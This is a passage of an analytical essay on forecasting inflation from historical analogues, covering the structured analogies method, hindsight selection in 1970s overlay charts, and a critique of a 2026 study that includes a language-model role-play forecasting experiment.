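The weight on an analogue should also fall as the forecast horizon lengthens. Suppose a forecaster gives the re-estimated 1970s equation half the weight at the start, and thinks a high-inflation regime has a 3 percent chance of ending each month. The weight falls to 35 percent after a year and 20 percent after two and a half years. For the 12 months to June 2023, the combined forecast would have been about 4.6 percent, compared with 8 percent from the 1970s equation alone and an actual rate of 3.0 percent. The 3 percent chance is a guess, though the reference class of past inflation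 shocks could inform it.

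## How well people forecast from analogues

The formulas for adjusting a forecast require someone to choose an analogue first. People often also use judgement, rather than a formula, to decide how well the past episode fits and what it implies. Researchers have tested how accurate such judgements are, though mostly on conflicts, projects and sales rather than inflation.

A story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows how easily people overlook relevant cases. He was working with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long their proposal would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such projects to think of similar ones. The man recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.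 The man had already known about the other teams when he made his own estimate but had not used them.

### The structured analogies method

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) propose a procedure for making better use of what experts know. They suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports the forecast they already favour and then stop looking. As an example, they retell how American officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, relying on the British port of Milford Haven as evidence that it would be safe. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

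The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, where possible, a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. Each expert notes the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
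5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers using a fixed rule.

The test based each forecast on the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar. One expert, considering a hostile bid for a telephone company, listed a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Each implied a different outcome. The forecast used the bank takeover, which implied that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

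The experts supply the analogies and ratings, and the rule turns them into a forecast. Green and Armstrong expected experts to be better at providing useful information than at combining it.

### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong sent experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time on average. They discarded answers from anyone who recognized the conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

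| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Supermarket sales deal | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
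| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

The 66 experts who relied on unaided judgement did little better than chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, and luck alone would produce an average difference that large about 4 percent of the time. However, two of the conflicts, the athletes' pay demand and the dispute over the dam, account for about three quarters of the net gain. The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports the same averages.

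The groups were also not random. Forty-four of the 106 unaided forecasts, including all eight for the dam, came from people whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who could not think of any. Grouping the forecasts by the instructions people received gives about 42 percent for structured analogies and 33 percent for unaided judgement. Structured analogies still do better, but by 9 points instead of 14.

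The most impressive result is for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, either themselves or through someone close to them. Their forecasts were 60 percent accurate, compared with 39 percent for the rest. But the 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so its standard error is roughly 10 percentage points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

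Green and Armstrong also compared experts by years of experience in conflict management, by familiarity with similar conflicts and by whether they had discussed the problem with others. None of these improved accuracy. When researchers divide the same answers in several ways, some groups will look good by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation here because Green and Armstrong had expected direct experience to help, but people who can recall several cases may also be better informed. The subgroup result is a good reason to look for such experts, but it doesn't show that making someone list a second analogy would raise their accuracy to 60 percent.

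The fixed rule seems to have improved accuracy too. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were 42 percent accurate. In the 22 cases where these forecasts contradicted the experts' own analogies, only 25 percent of the forecasts were right, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies. Each was 39 or 40 percent accurate, which was worse than using only each expert's closest analogy. In contrast, Kang and colleagues' statistical forecasts improved when they used hundreds of matches instead of one. The results probably differ because an expert's second and third analogies are often much weaker than the first. They may be useful mainly for comparison with the first.

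An inflation forecaster would struggle to meet the conditions for the 60 percent result. The United States had only six postwar episodes of inflation above 5 percent before 2021, and few economists working that year had been in the profession in the 1970s.

### Weaker results in later tests

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to forecast the results of two government programmes in a European country, one that subsidized laptops for students and one that trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and another twenty thought of analogies before forecasting.

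The average error was 95 percent of the outcome without analogies and 87 percent with them. Analogies made the forecasts worse on two of the five questions, including how many parents would take up subsidized broadband. The experts also gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 38 percent of the time without analogies and 36 percent with them, so thinking of past cases did not reduce overconfidence.

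This was a weak version of the method, because the experts made the final forecasts themselves and thought of fewer than one analogy each on average. A group of five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner had an average error of only 43 percent. But this was a single group whose members all had high expertise, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

A test on a large engineering project provides even less support. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked business students what share of its objectives a disguised space mission would achieve. There were five possible answers, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Accuracy was 22.6 percent for unaided judgement and 27.3 percent when the students used analogies.

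Both percentages represent 12 correct answers. The rate rose because fewer students took part the second time. Groups of students did better, at 57 percent, but by then they had seen the question twice, and they could use the internet during the discussion.

Green and Armstrong describe a 1993 test in which forecasts of sales promotions based on similar past promotions were no more accurate than an expert buyer's, although promotions should suit analogues well because shops run many of them and record the results. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2018) gave forecasters the average increase in sales from past promotions, along with other information about the coming one. The extra information distracted them from the average, much as the details of Kahneman's project had distracted his team from the record of other projects.

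*Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, by Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, applies the method to economics, but to demonstrate its potential rather than measure its accuracy. The evidence from conflicts therefore supports using the method on inflation only indirectly. A conflict ends in one of a few distinct ways, whereas an inflation forecaster has to predict both a level and how long it will last.

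### What brings an analogy to mind

Structured analogies depend on the cases that experts remember, and people may remember a case for poor reasons. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis, whose description included irrelevant similarities to various historical events. These similarities changed the students' recommendations.

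Sports experts made a similar mistake. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

These are surface similarities, not the shared causal relations that make an analogy useful. The same problem could affect inflation forecasts. The oil shocks of 1979 and 2026 both began with a crisis in Iran, which makes the comparison easy to think of but provides little evidence about wages or monetary policy.

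More recent experiments suggest that such influences can be small. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) ran four experiments on whether supposed lessons of history change people's predictions about real events. In two of them, participants read an explanation of the Second World War that blamed either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read an invented news article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and predicted how Iran would behave.

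If the lessons worked, people should have been more pessimistic when American policy matched the mistake they had just read about. The first experiment, with 132 students in Belgium, found that they were. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers meant more optimism about Iran, the average was about −12 when policy matched the mistake and 0 when it did not. In a repeat with 392 British participants, the average was about 14 in both cases.

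The effect across all four experiments was very small, at 0.08 standard deviations. It was about 0.24 for people who knew less than average about the present situation. This fits the idea that people rely on an analogy when they have little other information.

Gilovich's students in 1981 recommended a response to an invented crisis about which they had no other information, while Ghilani's team later asked participants to predict real events on which many already had views. An economist who follows inflation closely may therefore be less easily swayed than Gilovich's students were, although the results from the coaches are a reason not to rely on that.

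### Learning from lived experience

People over 60 in 2021 did not need a researcher to remind them of the 1970s. In a 2016 model by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, which Stevanović uses to interpret the surge, people learn about inflation mainly from the years they have lived through. Each person behaves as if fitting a first-order autoregression, the simplest model of persistence, to those years. When new data arrive, the person revises the estimates by a fraction of the latest surprise. That fraction, called the gain, is

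γ = θ/(years of experience)

With θ = 3, for instance, someone with 15 years of experience has a gain of 0.2 and someone with 45 years has a gain of about 0.07. If inflation is 5 points above what they consider normal, the younger person's idea of normal inflation rises by 1 point and the older person's by a third of a point. Older people therefore give past inflation more weight and revise their idea of normal more slowly.

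The model also shows how much the 1970s should still matter. For a person with A years of experience, the weight on the period between years a and b is approximately

(b/A)^θ − (a/A)^θ

Suppose someone born in 1950 has been learning about inflation since birth, and inflation in 1973–80 was 6 points higher than in the rest of their life. If θ is 1, all years count equally, so 1973–80 has a weight of 11 percent in 2021 and raises the person's idea of normal inflation by 0.7 points. If θ is 3, recent years count for more, so the weight falls to 5 percent and the increase to 0.3 points.

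### Did older people recognize the 1970s?

The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks American households what inflation they expect over the next year. Stevanović reports that before 2020, people over 60 expected about half a percentage point more inflation than people under 40. In February 2021, the older group expected 4.0 percent and the younger group 3.0. The difference grew to almost 2 points by the middle of the year, when the older group expected nearly 6 percent.

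About half of the February difference was therefore long-standing. Older people were closer to the eventual outcome partly because they had always expected more inflation.

The later widening is not clear evidence of recognition either. Suppose an older person thinks inflation is normally 3.2 percent, with a persistence of 0.5, and a younger person thinks it is normally 2.5 percent, with a persistence of 0.2. Each forecasts next year's inflation as their normal rate plus their persistence times the current gap from that rate.

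| Current inflation | Older person's forecast | Younger person's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.85% | 2.5% | 0.35 points |
| 7% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 points |

These invented figures match the survey's general pattern, although neither person has compared the present with the 1970s or changed how they forecast. Someone who believes inflation tends to last will always react more strongly when it rises.

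The February figures are better evidence of recognition, because the difference between the age groups had already doubled before consumer prices rose much. Older people may have seen something familiar in that winter's government spending and supply problems. But the survey comparison does not adjust for other differences between the groups, such as what they buy or how they viewed the new administration.

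Other work suggests that experience does affect expectations. Stevanović, Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025) found that people who recall past inflation expect higher inflation and are less uncertain. Experiencing simulated inflation in a laboratory also had a lasting effect on participants' beliefs. These findings support a causal link between experience and expectations, but they do not show that the resulting forecasts are more accurate.

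The older group was also more confident, giving narrower ranges for future inflation than younger people did, both in calm years and in 2021. Stevanović sees this as a sign that they read the evidence more precisely. But their confidence hardly depended on the circumstances, so it could equally be a habit. Even their forecast of nearly 6 percent was well below the 9.1 percent that inflation reached in June 2022.

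### The cost in calm years

Expecting high inflation is useful only if being right in the occasional high-inflation year outweighs the errors in calm years. Stevanović does not measure how accurate the two age groups are in calm years. As a rough illustration, suppose inflation in a calm year is 2 percent, younger people expect 2.5 percent and older people expect 3 percent. The older group's error is then half a percentage point larger in each such year.

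In mid-2021 the older group expected inflation of about 6 percent over the next year, and the younger group expected about 4 percent. Inflation was 9.1 percent, so the older group was 2 points closer. Measured by the size of the errors, that advantage offsets the older group's larger errors in only four calm years. Squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight, and the advantage then offsets about 22 calm years.

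The Great Moderation lasted about 35 years before the pandemic. Someone who came out of the 1970s overestimating inflation by half a point every year would have lost more than they gained by either measure. Overestimating would still make sense for a person or central bank that cared mainly about avoiding a disaster.

Younger people's forecasts were probably more accurate in the year after the peak. Older people still expected higher inflation than younger people did in 2022, but the rate had fallen to 3.0 percent by June 2023. By 2024 the difference between the groups had almost vanished, as the model would predict once younger people had experienced high inflation themselves.

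### Language models in the role of economists

There is no comparable survey of professional forecasters by age, so Stevanović tried to simulate one with two large language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o. He gave each model the economic data available at four dates in 2021 and asked for monthly inflation forecasts for the whole year. The instructions were the same each time except for the role:

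- The "experienced" economist had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo, the stagflation that followed and the Volcker disinflation.
- The "young" economist had started in the mid-2000s and knew high inflation only from textbooks.
- A neutral economist had no stated history.

Stevanović ran each combination five times per model, which produced 120 forecasts. With the January data, forecasts for 2021 averaged 3.87 percent in the experienced role and 2.42 percent in the young role. The neutral role fell between them at every date. Written explanations from the experienced role treated money growth of 25 percent as a strong warning of inflation, while those from the young role dismissed it as noise.

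Even the experienced role's January forecast was far below the actual 6.93 percent and only slightly above the 3.52 percent from Stevanović's unadjusted equation. The young role's forecast was almost the same as the 2.48 percent that professional forecasters gave in February.

The difference between the roles fell to 0.38 points in the October data. Stevanović interprets this as learning, because the young economist in the Malmendier and Nagel model should revise more quickly. But by October nine months of the year were known and both roles reported the same figures for them, so only the last three months could differ. The final column below excludes the known months.

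| Data used | Experienced role | Young role | Difference for the whole year | Difference for the months still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 2.3 |
| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 1.5 |

In October the two roles disagreed about the future as much as they had in January. Most of the apparent learning is arithmetic.

### When a model already knows the outcome

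The more serious problem is training leakage: both language models were trained on text written after 2021, including the inflation figures they were supposed to forecast. Stevanović told the models to ignore anything after the forecast date, but nobody can verify that such an instruction removes the influence of what a model has learned.

His solution is to study only the difference between the roles. Suppose each forecast is the sum of what the role would have produced without leakage, μ, and the effect of the leakage, λ. The difference between the experienced role E and the young role Y is then

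(μ_E − μ_Y) + (λ_E − λ_Y)

If leakage raises both forecasts by the same amount, however large, the second part is zero and the difference reflects only the roles.

Leakage may not affect both roles equally. The experienced role's instructions mention the oil embargo, stagflation and Volcker, as do many articles about the inflation of 2021, so these words could make a model draw more heavily on what it learned about 2021. If both roles would have forecast 2.5 percent without leakage, and leakage added 1.4 points to the experienced role's forecast and nothing to the young role's, the result would be almost identical to January's.

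Stevanović acknowledges this risk and gives three reasons to think it is limited. First, the embargo and Volcker also appear in older textbooks, while the young role's instructions mention the Great Moderation and the 2008 crisis, which later commentary on 2021 also discusses. This makes unequal leakage less certain but does not rule it out. Second, he argues that leakage could not easily explain why the difference narrowed over the year, but the narrowing mostly disappears without the known months. Third, the neutral role always fell in the middle, but that would also happen if the neutral instructions prompted less recall of 2021 than the experienced ones and more than the young ones.

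Even if leakage were equal, there would be another problem, because the instructions for the young role are to base the outlook on the low, steady inflation of the previous twenty years. A model that follows them will forecast low inflation whether or not experience has that effect on real economists. The experiment shows that a description of someone's career can change a language model's forecast by more than a point, which is useful to anyone who forecasts with these models, but it is much weaker evidence about how people learn from the past.

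A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before 2021, or ask for forecasts of something that has not happened yet, such as American inflation in 2027. It would also describe each economist's career without stating their views on inflation.

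## Analogues chosen with hindsight

Hindsight selection means choosing an analogue, or its dates and features, with knowledge of the outcome it is supposed to predict. Even an honest researcher can do this. Anyone who picks an analogue for 2021 after the year is over knows the outcome, and a language model asked to forecast 2021 may know it too. In 2011 oil was expensive and American interest rates were close to zero, but someone who knows how 2021 turned out is unlikely to choose 2011 as the guide, because no lasting surge in inflation followed.

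Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once you know what happened, that it was easier to predict than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with descriptions of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had read how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Someone can have this bias without choosing an analogue, for example by concluding that the forecasters of December 2020 should have known better. But the bias makes hindsight selection harder to notice, because the chosen analogue soon seems like the one anybody would have picked.

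An overfitted equation with twelve adjustable coefficients can reproduce any twelve months of inflation exactly and still forecast the thirteenth badly. An out-of-sample test usually exposes overfitting, but it does not expose hindsight selection if the researcher already knew the outcome used in the test. Stevanović's equation for inflation has only three coefficients, so the choice of months used to estimate them is a greater risk than overfitting.

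### How choice produces a match

Suppose an unrelated past episode has a 5 percent chance of closely resembling the present by luck. If a forecaster checks 20 independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them matches is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A close match is therefore likely even if all 20 are unrelated to the present. The more candidates the forecaster tried, the weaker a match is as evidence. The table assumes that a true analogue would match 80 percent of the time and that at most one candidate is a true analogue.

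| Candidates tried | Chance of a match if none is a true analogue | Chance of a match if one is | Odds in favour of a true analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 84% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | 92% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 to 1 |

The odds apply if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. A match with an episode named in advance is strong evidence, but the same match provides almost no evidence if it was found by searching through 20 episodes.

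The United States had only six episodes of inflation above 5 percent between 1945 and 2020, but a forecaster can draw many candidate analogues from them by choosing where each episode starts, which price index to use and whether to rescale it. With twelve possible starting months, two indices and the option to rescale, six episodes become 288 candidates. Most of these overlap, since moving a window by one month changes little, so they count as far fewer than 288 independent tries. The search can also be spread across many people. If a hundred analysts each draw one chart, the most striking one will circulate and nobody will see the rest.

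Some choices made in aligning two inflation series guarantee part of the match. A single rise and fall in inflation has a date, a height and a width. Shifting the past series in time makes the dates of the peaks agree, and rescaling it makes their heights agree, so only the width is left to compare.

### The chart that lays recent inflation over the 1970s

The best-known chart of this kind overlays recent American inflation on that of the 1970s. Smith jokingly calls it a "chart crime". The version he reproduces shifts the older series forward by 47 years and 7 months, so the double-digit peak of March 1980 falls in October 2027.

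The lag seems to have been chosen to line up the first peaks, since delaying the peak of December 1974 by 571 months puts it in July 2022, one month after the actual peak. The choice of lag would then explain why the peaks match. The decline afterward is a fairer comparison. Inflation fell faster the second time, losing 67 percent of its peak value in the 12 months after June 2022, compared with 61 percent in the 24 months after December 1974.

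Other alignments are just as easy to defend. The table shows when the next peak would come under five of them.

| Events lined up | Lag in months | Next peak |
|---|---|---|
| First peaks, as in the chart | 571 | October 2027 |
| First month of inflation at 5 percent or more (April 1973 and May 2021) | 577 | April 2028 |
| 1973 embargo and the invasion of Ukraine | 580 | July 2028 |
| Loss of Iranian oil in January 1979 and the war of February 2026 | 565 | April 2027 |
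| Peak of December 1969 and peak of June 2022 | 630 | June 2027 |

The choice of lag matters even though the dates are only 15 months apart. In the last row, the surge of 2022 corresponds to the late 1960s, so the peak still to come is the equivalent of December 1974. In the other four rows, the equivalent of that peak is already in the past. A forecaster using the last row would expect a counterpart to the first big oil shock of the 1970s in the next few years, while one using the other rows would expect a counterpart to the second.

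According to Money Moves Markets' *Why inflation pessimism is premature*, many commentators had proposed this late-1960s version by August 2025. The article itself relies on the Kondratyev cycle, a supposed tendency for world inflation to peak about every 54 years. It puts the last two great peaks in 1919 and 1974 and forecasts another in the late 2020s. Two peaks give only one interval, which is very little evidence of a cycle.

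Still, the article makes a good point about the choice of series. Only American consumer price inflation peaked higher in 1980 than in 1974. American producer prices and consumer prices averaged across the major economies both rose fastest in 1974, so a chart of either would not suggest that a second, higher peak follows the first.

The article also checks for a cause, which the overlay chart does not. Growth in the broad money supply rose above 10 percent before the inflation of the late 1960s, and reached the mid-teens in 1971, before the surge of 1972–74. In August 2025 money growth had recovered only to a normal rate. The article therefore concludes that the conditions for a second surge were not yet in place, even though its own cycle predicted one.

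The chart's vertical scale matters more than its lag. If the forecaster copies the old series without rescaling it, the second peak is 14.7 percent. If the forecaster shrinks the series so that the first peaks match, the second peak is 11.0 percent. At a lag of 571 months, July 2026 corresponds to December 1978, when inflation was 9.0 percent, or 6.7 percent after rescaling. Actual inflation was 4.25 percent in the May 2026 release and 3.7 percent in September. The chart had the direction right but was already at least 2 points too high on either scale.

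Smith had written about the same chart three years earlier. Anyone who published it in 2023 and predicted a second rise was making a real forecast, since the outcome was still unknown. The chart's supporters deserve credit for that, but the forecast should be judged on the lag and scale used in 2023, not on those that fit best now.

### Whether the inflation of 2026 proved the chart right

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, published a similar comparison on 31 August 2025. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top economist Torsten Slok warns of an 'inflation mountain'*, it compared core consumer prices with those of 1974–82. In the earlier series, a second "mountain" of inflation began around 1978, which would put the start of the next one in autumn 2025. Slok wrote that the risk of another mountain was rising because of tariffs, a weaker dollar and disagreement within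 the Federal Reserve.

Inflation did rise, from 2.6 percent in July 2025 to 2.9 percent in February 2026 and 3.8 percent in April, as measured by the personal consumption expenditures index. Only a quarter of that increase came before the war with Iran began at the end of February. The tariffs that Slok named may have contributed to that quarter. The rest came after a strait closed and the price of oil jumped, neither of which was among his reasons.

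A war in 2026 is not evidence that the chart was right, because nothing in the path of prices from 1974 to 1982 could have caused it. The timing was a coincidence, and not a very unlikely one. If an unrelated shock pushes inflation up in one year out of five, a warning of higher inflation within two years will come true 36 percent of the time. Slok's warning was also cautious. It included no figure for how high inflation would go and no date by which it should have risen, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

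The reasons inflation rose also matter for the next forecast. If oil caused most of the rise, inflation should ease once oil becomes cheaper, unless wages start to follow prices. Slok worried that the Fed might cut interest rates too early and have to reverse course, as it did in the 1970s. Inflation would then persist even if oil prices fell. A forecaster who counts 2026 as a success for the chart may therefore trust the wrong mechanism in 2027.

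### What forecasters could have known in December 2020

Stevanović's 2026 study is far more careful than a chart with a lag chosen to make two periods line up, but it appeared after the outcome was known. His claim that a forecaster could have chosen the 1970s as an analogue in December 2020 depends on the evidence available then about supply chains, oil prices and economic policy.

For supply chains, he relies on the New York Fed's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index, which he puts at 4.0 standard deviations above its average in December 2020. The index did not exist then. The bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2022), introduced it on 4 January 2022, and the New York Fed (2022) began publishing it monthly that May.

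The value also seems to be wrong. Investment Wiki's *Supply Chain*, which reproduces a later version of the index, lists 1.68 for December 2020 and 4.40 for December 2021. The gap between 1.68 and 4.0 is much larger than the bank's revision of about half a point to the October 2021 figure. FreightWaves' *New index measures supply chain pressure* reported 4.43 for that month when the index first appeared, and the later version has 3.91. Liberty Street Economics' *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index* (2023) gives the highest reading on record as 4.3, so a value of 4.0 belongs near the peak of the disruption, about a year after the forecast date.

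Even the correct value contains some hindsight. To build the index, the bank's economists took 27 series on shipping costs, delivery times, order backlogs and stocks of materials. They removed the part of each that demand could explain, extracted what the series had in common between 1997 and 2021, and measured every month against the average for the whole period. The reading for December 2020 therefore depends partly on data from 2021. The index also starts in 1997, so it has no value for 1973 to compare with later readings.

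A weaker version of the argument still holds. Liberty Street Economics notes that readings more than one standard deviation from the average were very rare before 2020, so a reading of 1.68 was unusual. The index was also climbing quickly that winter, and a forecaster could have seen the same strain in shipping costs and delivery times. But the pressure was not unprecedented, since the later version of the index shows 3.32 for April 2020.

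The evidence from oil depends on whether one compares the price's level or its growth. Stevanović matched months by growth. He explains that oil was only moderately expensive at the end of 2020, but its price was rising at a rate comparable to that of 1973–74. Matching by level would therefore have made the 1970s oil shocks look much less relevant. Growth may well be the better measure, because rising prices, rather than high ones, add to inflation. But oil was also recovering from its collapse in the spring of 2020, and such a rebound can look the same as a loss of supply.

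The clearest sign of hindsight is the choice of months for the intercept correction, which adds past forecast errors to the current forecast. Stevanović took the errors from February 1978 to January 1979 because inflation then closely resembled "the configuration observed in early 2021", which a forecaster in December 2020 could not have seen. It is also unclear why the errors should come from five years after the 1973 embargo, when the signals he cites for choosing the 1970s point to the embargo itself.

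His data begin in 1960, which leaves out the postwar inflation of 1946–48, the analogue that the White House economists preferred in July 2021. He explains in a footnote why he rejects the Korean War and 2008, but does not discuss 1946–48. The monthly database he used starts around 1960, so he probably did not choose that date to favour the 1970s. Even so, the start date excluded a strong rival to the 1970s from the comparison.

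Other parts of the study use only information available at the forecast date. He fitted the equations to the data as published in January 2021, without later revisions. He also based the form of the equations on earlier research, including a large comparison from 2019 in which that form was among the best for American inflation.

### Was the 1970s analogue really in use in 2021?

Stevanović reports that he applied the same approach in May 2021, with the 1970s as the reference, and got forecasts far above any others available. The study gives no figures for those forecasts and cites no publication, so readers cannot check the claim. A dated copy would be the best answer to the charge of hindsight, but a high forecast was still easier to make in May 2021 than in December 2020, because by May he could see that prices had risen at an annual rate of 6.3 percent in March.

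Economists were already making the comparison with the 1970s in 2021, so it was not invented with hindsight. In May of that year Roach (2021), who had started his career at the Federal Reserve fifty years earlier, asked whether the latest price increases were a sign of another long inflation. Later that year Ricardo Reis drew worrying parallels with the 1970s. Gorodnichenko (2021) found Reis's analysis convincing but thought a repeat unlikely, and warned that any forecast was hugely uncertain.

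But it was one of several analogues in circulation. The White House and Krugman favoured the late 1940s, and some opponents of that year's pandemic relief package pointed to the late 1960s. With that many to choose from, one was likely to look good whatever happened. *Why did almost no one see the inflation coming* (2022) reports that none of the major private or official forecasters had expected the inflation of 2021. Praising the few people who did, without counting how often they had warned of inflation before, is also selection with hindsight, of forecasters instead of episodes.

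### How much the forecast depends on the choices

Anyone worried about hindsight can repeat the forecast with other choices and see how much it changes. Stevanović did this for the version that refits the equation to the 1970s, trying every combination of eight starting years (1970 to 1977) and seven final years (1978 to 1984). Of the 56 windows, 34 gave an average forecast for 2021 between 5.5 and 8.5 percent, a range that includes the actual 6.93 percent.

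He also chose 1973–80 over windows that fit better. The years 1973–82 would have given exactly 6.93 percent, and 1975–82 would have given 6.94. This is good evidence that he did not choose the window to match the answer.

However, the 56 windows overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. All of them include 1977 and 1978, and most share several more years. They show that once someone has decided to use the 1970s, the forecast does not depend on exactly where the window starts and ends. Varying the window does not test the harder question of whether to use the 1970s at all.

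The forecast based on 1973–80 depends on the software used to calculate it. Two programs fitted the same equation to the same years and gave forecasts of 6.19 and 7.69 percent, which were 0.74 points below the outcome and 0.76 points above it. The 1.5-point gap between the forecasts is larger than the error in either. Stevanović attributes the gap to differences in how the programs search for the best-fitting coefficients. With only 96 months of data, quite different combinations of coefficients probably fit almost equally well. His main results use the lower forecast, while the test of 56 windows uses the program that gave the higher one.

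The intercept correction is much more sensitive to the starting date. Starting dates from September 1977 to April 1979 consistently gave forecasts between 6 and 8 percent, but these are only 20 of the 96 months from 1973 to 1980. Starting dates in 1974 and 1975 gave forecasts that prices would fall in 2021. Inflation dropped during the recession that followed the first oil shock, so the equation's forecasts had been too high, and adding those errors pushed the forecast for 2021 in the wrong direction. A forecaster who agreed that the 1970s were the right analogue could still have predicted deflation by choosing one of these starting dates.

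As another check, the table shows forecasts from different equations. The first number in brackets is how many past months of inflation the equation uses, and the second, if there is one, is how many past surprises it uses. The forecasts are averages for 2021, in percent.

| Equation | Unadjusted | Intercept correction | Averaged intercept correction | Refitted to 1973–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1) | 3.52 | 6.83 | 5.00 | 6.19 |
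| AR(1) | 3.72 | 7.94 | 9.44 | 8.68 |
| AR(4) | 3.46 | 6.48 | 7.32 | 7.27 |
| ARMA(2,1) | 3.44 | 6.09 | 5.11 | 8.09 |

All twelve adjusted forecasts are well above the four unadjusted ones, so the 1970s analogue implies high inflation whichever equation one uses. But the adjusted forecasts range from 5.00 to 9.44 percent. The study's most quoted result, 6.83 percent, is the closest of the twelve to the outcome.

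### The test on 1979

Forecasting a different episode is a more demanding check. Starting from December 1978, Stevanović used the inflation of 1973–75 to forecast inflation in 1979, when prices rose at an average annual rate of 12.45 percent. The last column, calculated from his monthly figures, gives the size of the errors regardless of their direction.

| Method | Forecast for 1979 | Error for the year, points | Average monthly miss, points |
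|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted equation | 8.00% | −4.45 | 4.5 |
| Intercept correction | 12.92% | +0.47 | 3.2 |
| Refitted to 1973–75 | 9.08% | −3.37 | 3.4 |
| Kernel weighting by oil price growth | 7.71% | −4.74 | 4.7 |

The intercept correction again came very close for the year, but its monthly forecasts were erratic, at 4.33 percent for July and 25.81 percent for August, when the actual rates were 13.22 and 11.45 percent. Refitting the equation removed only about a quarter of the error. Kernel weighting, which had the smallest monthly errors for 2021, was worse than making no adjustment, because oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978 and the method gave little weight to the first oil shock.

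The success of the intercept correction also supports the oil-shock analogue less than it seems to. The correction used errors from the twelve months of 1973, but the Arab embargo began only on 19 October, and for most of that year food pushed up inflation more than energy did. The errors therefore largely reflect a rise in inflation that the oil shock did not cause.

The starting date matters here too. The errors from 1974 and 1975 were large enough to pull a 3.5 percent forecast below zero, so adding them to the 8.00 percent forecast for 1979 would have given less than 4.5 percent. A forecaster in December 1978 would have had to decide whether the economy was at the start of a surge, as in early 1973, or near the peak of one, as in late 1974, and the test does not show how.

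Stevanović calls the exercise a genuine out-of-sample validation, and it is one in the sense that all the borrowed data existed in December 1978. But he chose 1979 knowing that inflation was high that year, and a method that raises forecasts will usually look good in such a year. Nobody can tell from two surges how often the method would have raised a false alarm.

### Safeguards against hindsight

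False alarms matter because the correction is expensive when it is wrong. Suppose the ordinary forecast is 3.5 percent and the corrected one 6.8. Inflation turns out to be 6.9 percent if a surge comes and 2.5 percent if it does not. Let q be the chance of a surge in years when the warning signs appear. Judged by average squared error, the correction pays only if

q × (3.4² − 0.1²) > (1 − q) × (4.3² − 1.0²)

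which requires q to be above 60 percent. Judged by the plain size of the errors, it has to be above 50 percent.

To estimate q, a forecaster has to find every year in which the signs appeared, including those in which no surge followed. Some candidates are years when the supply-chain index rose. Liberty Street Economics describes a substantial rise in 2011, after an earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand, and another in 2017–18, during the trade dispute between the United States and China. The 2011 case is especially useful because American monetary policy was very loose at the time. Anyone who had added the 1978 errors to an ordinary forecast in those years would have predicted a surge that did not happen.

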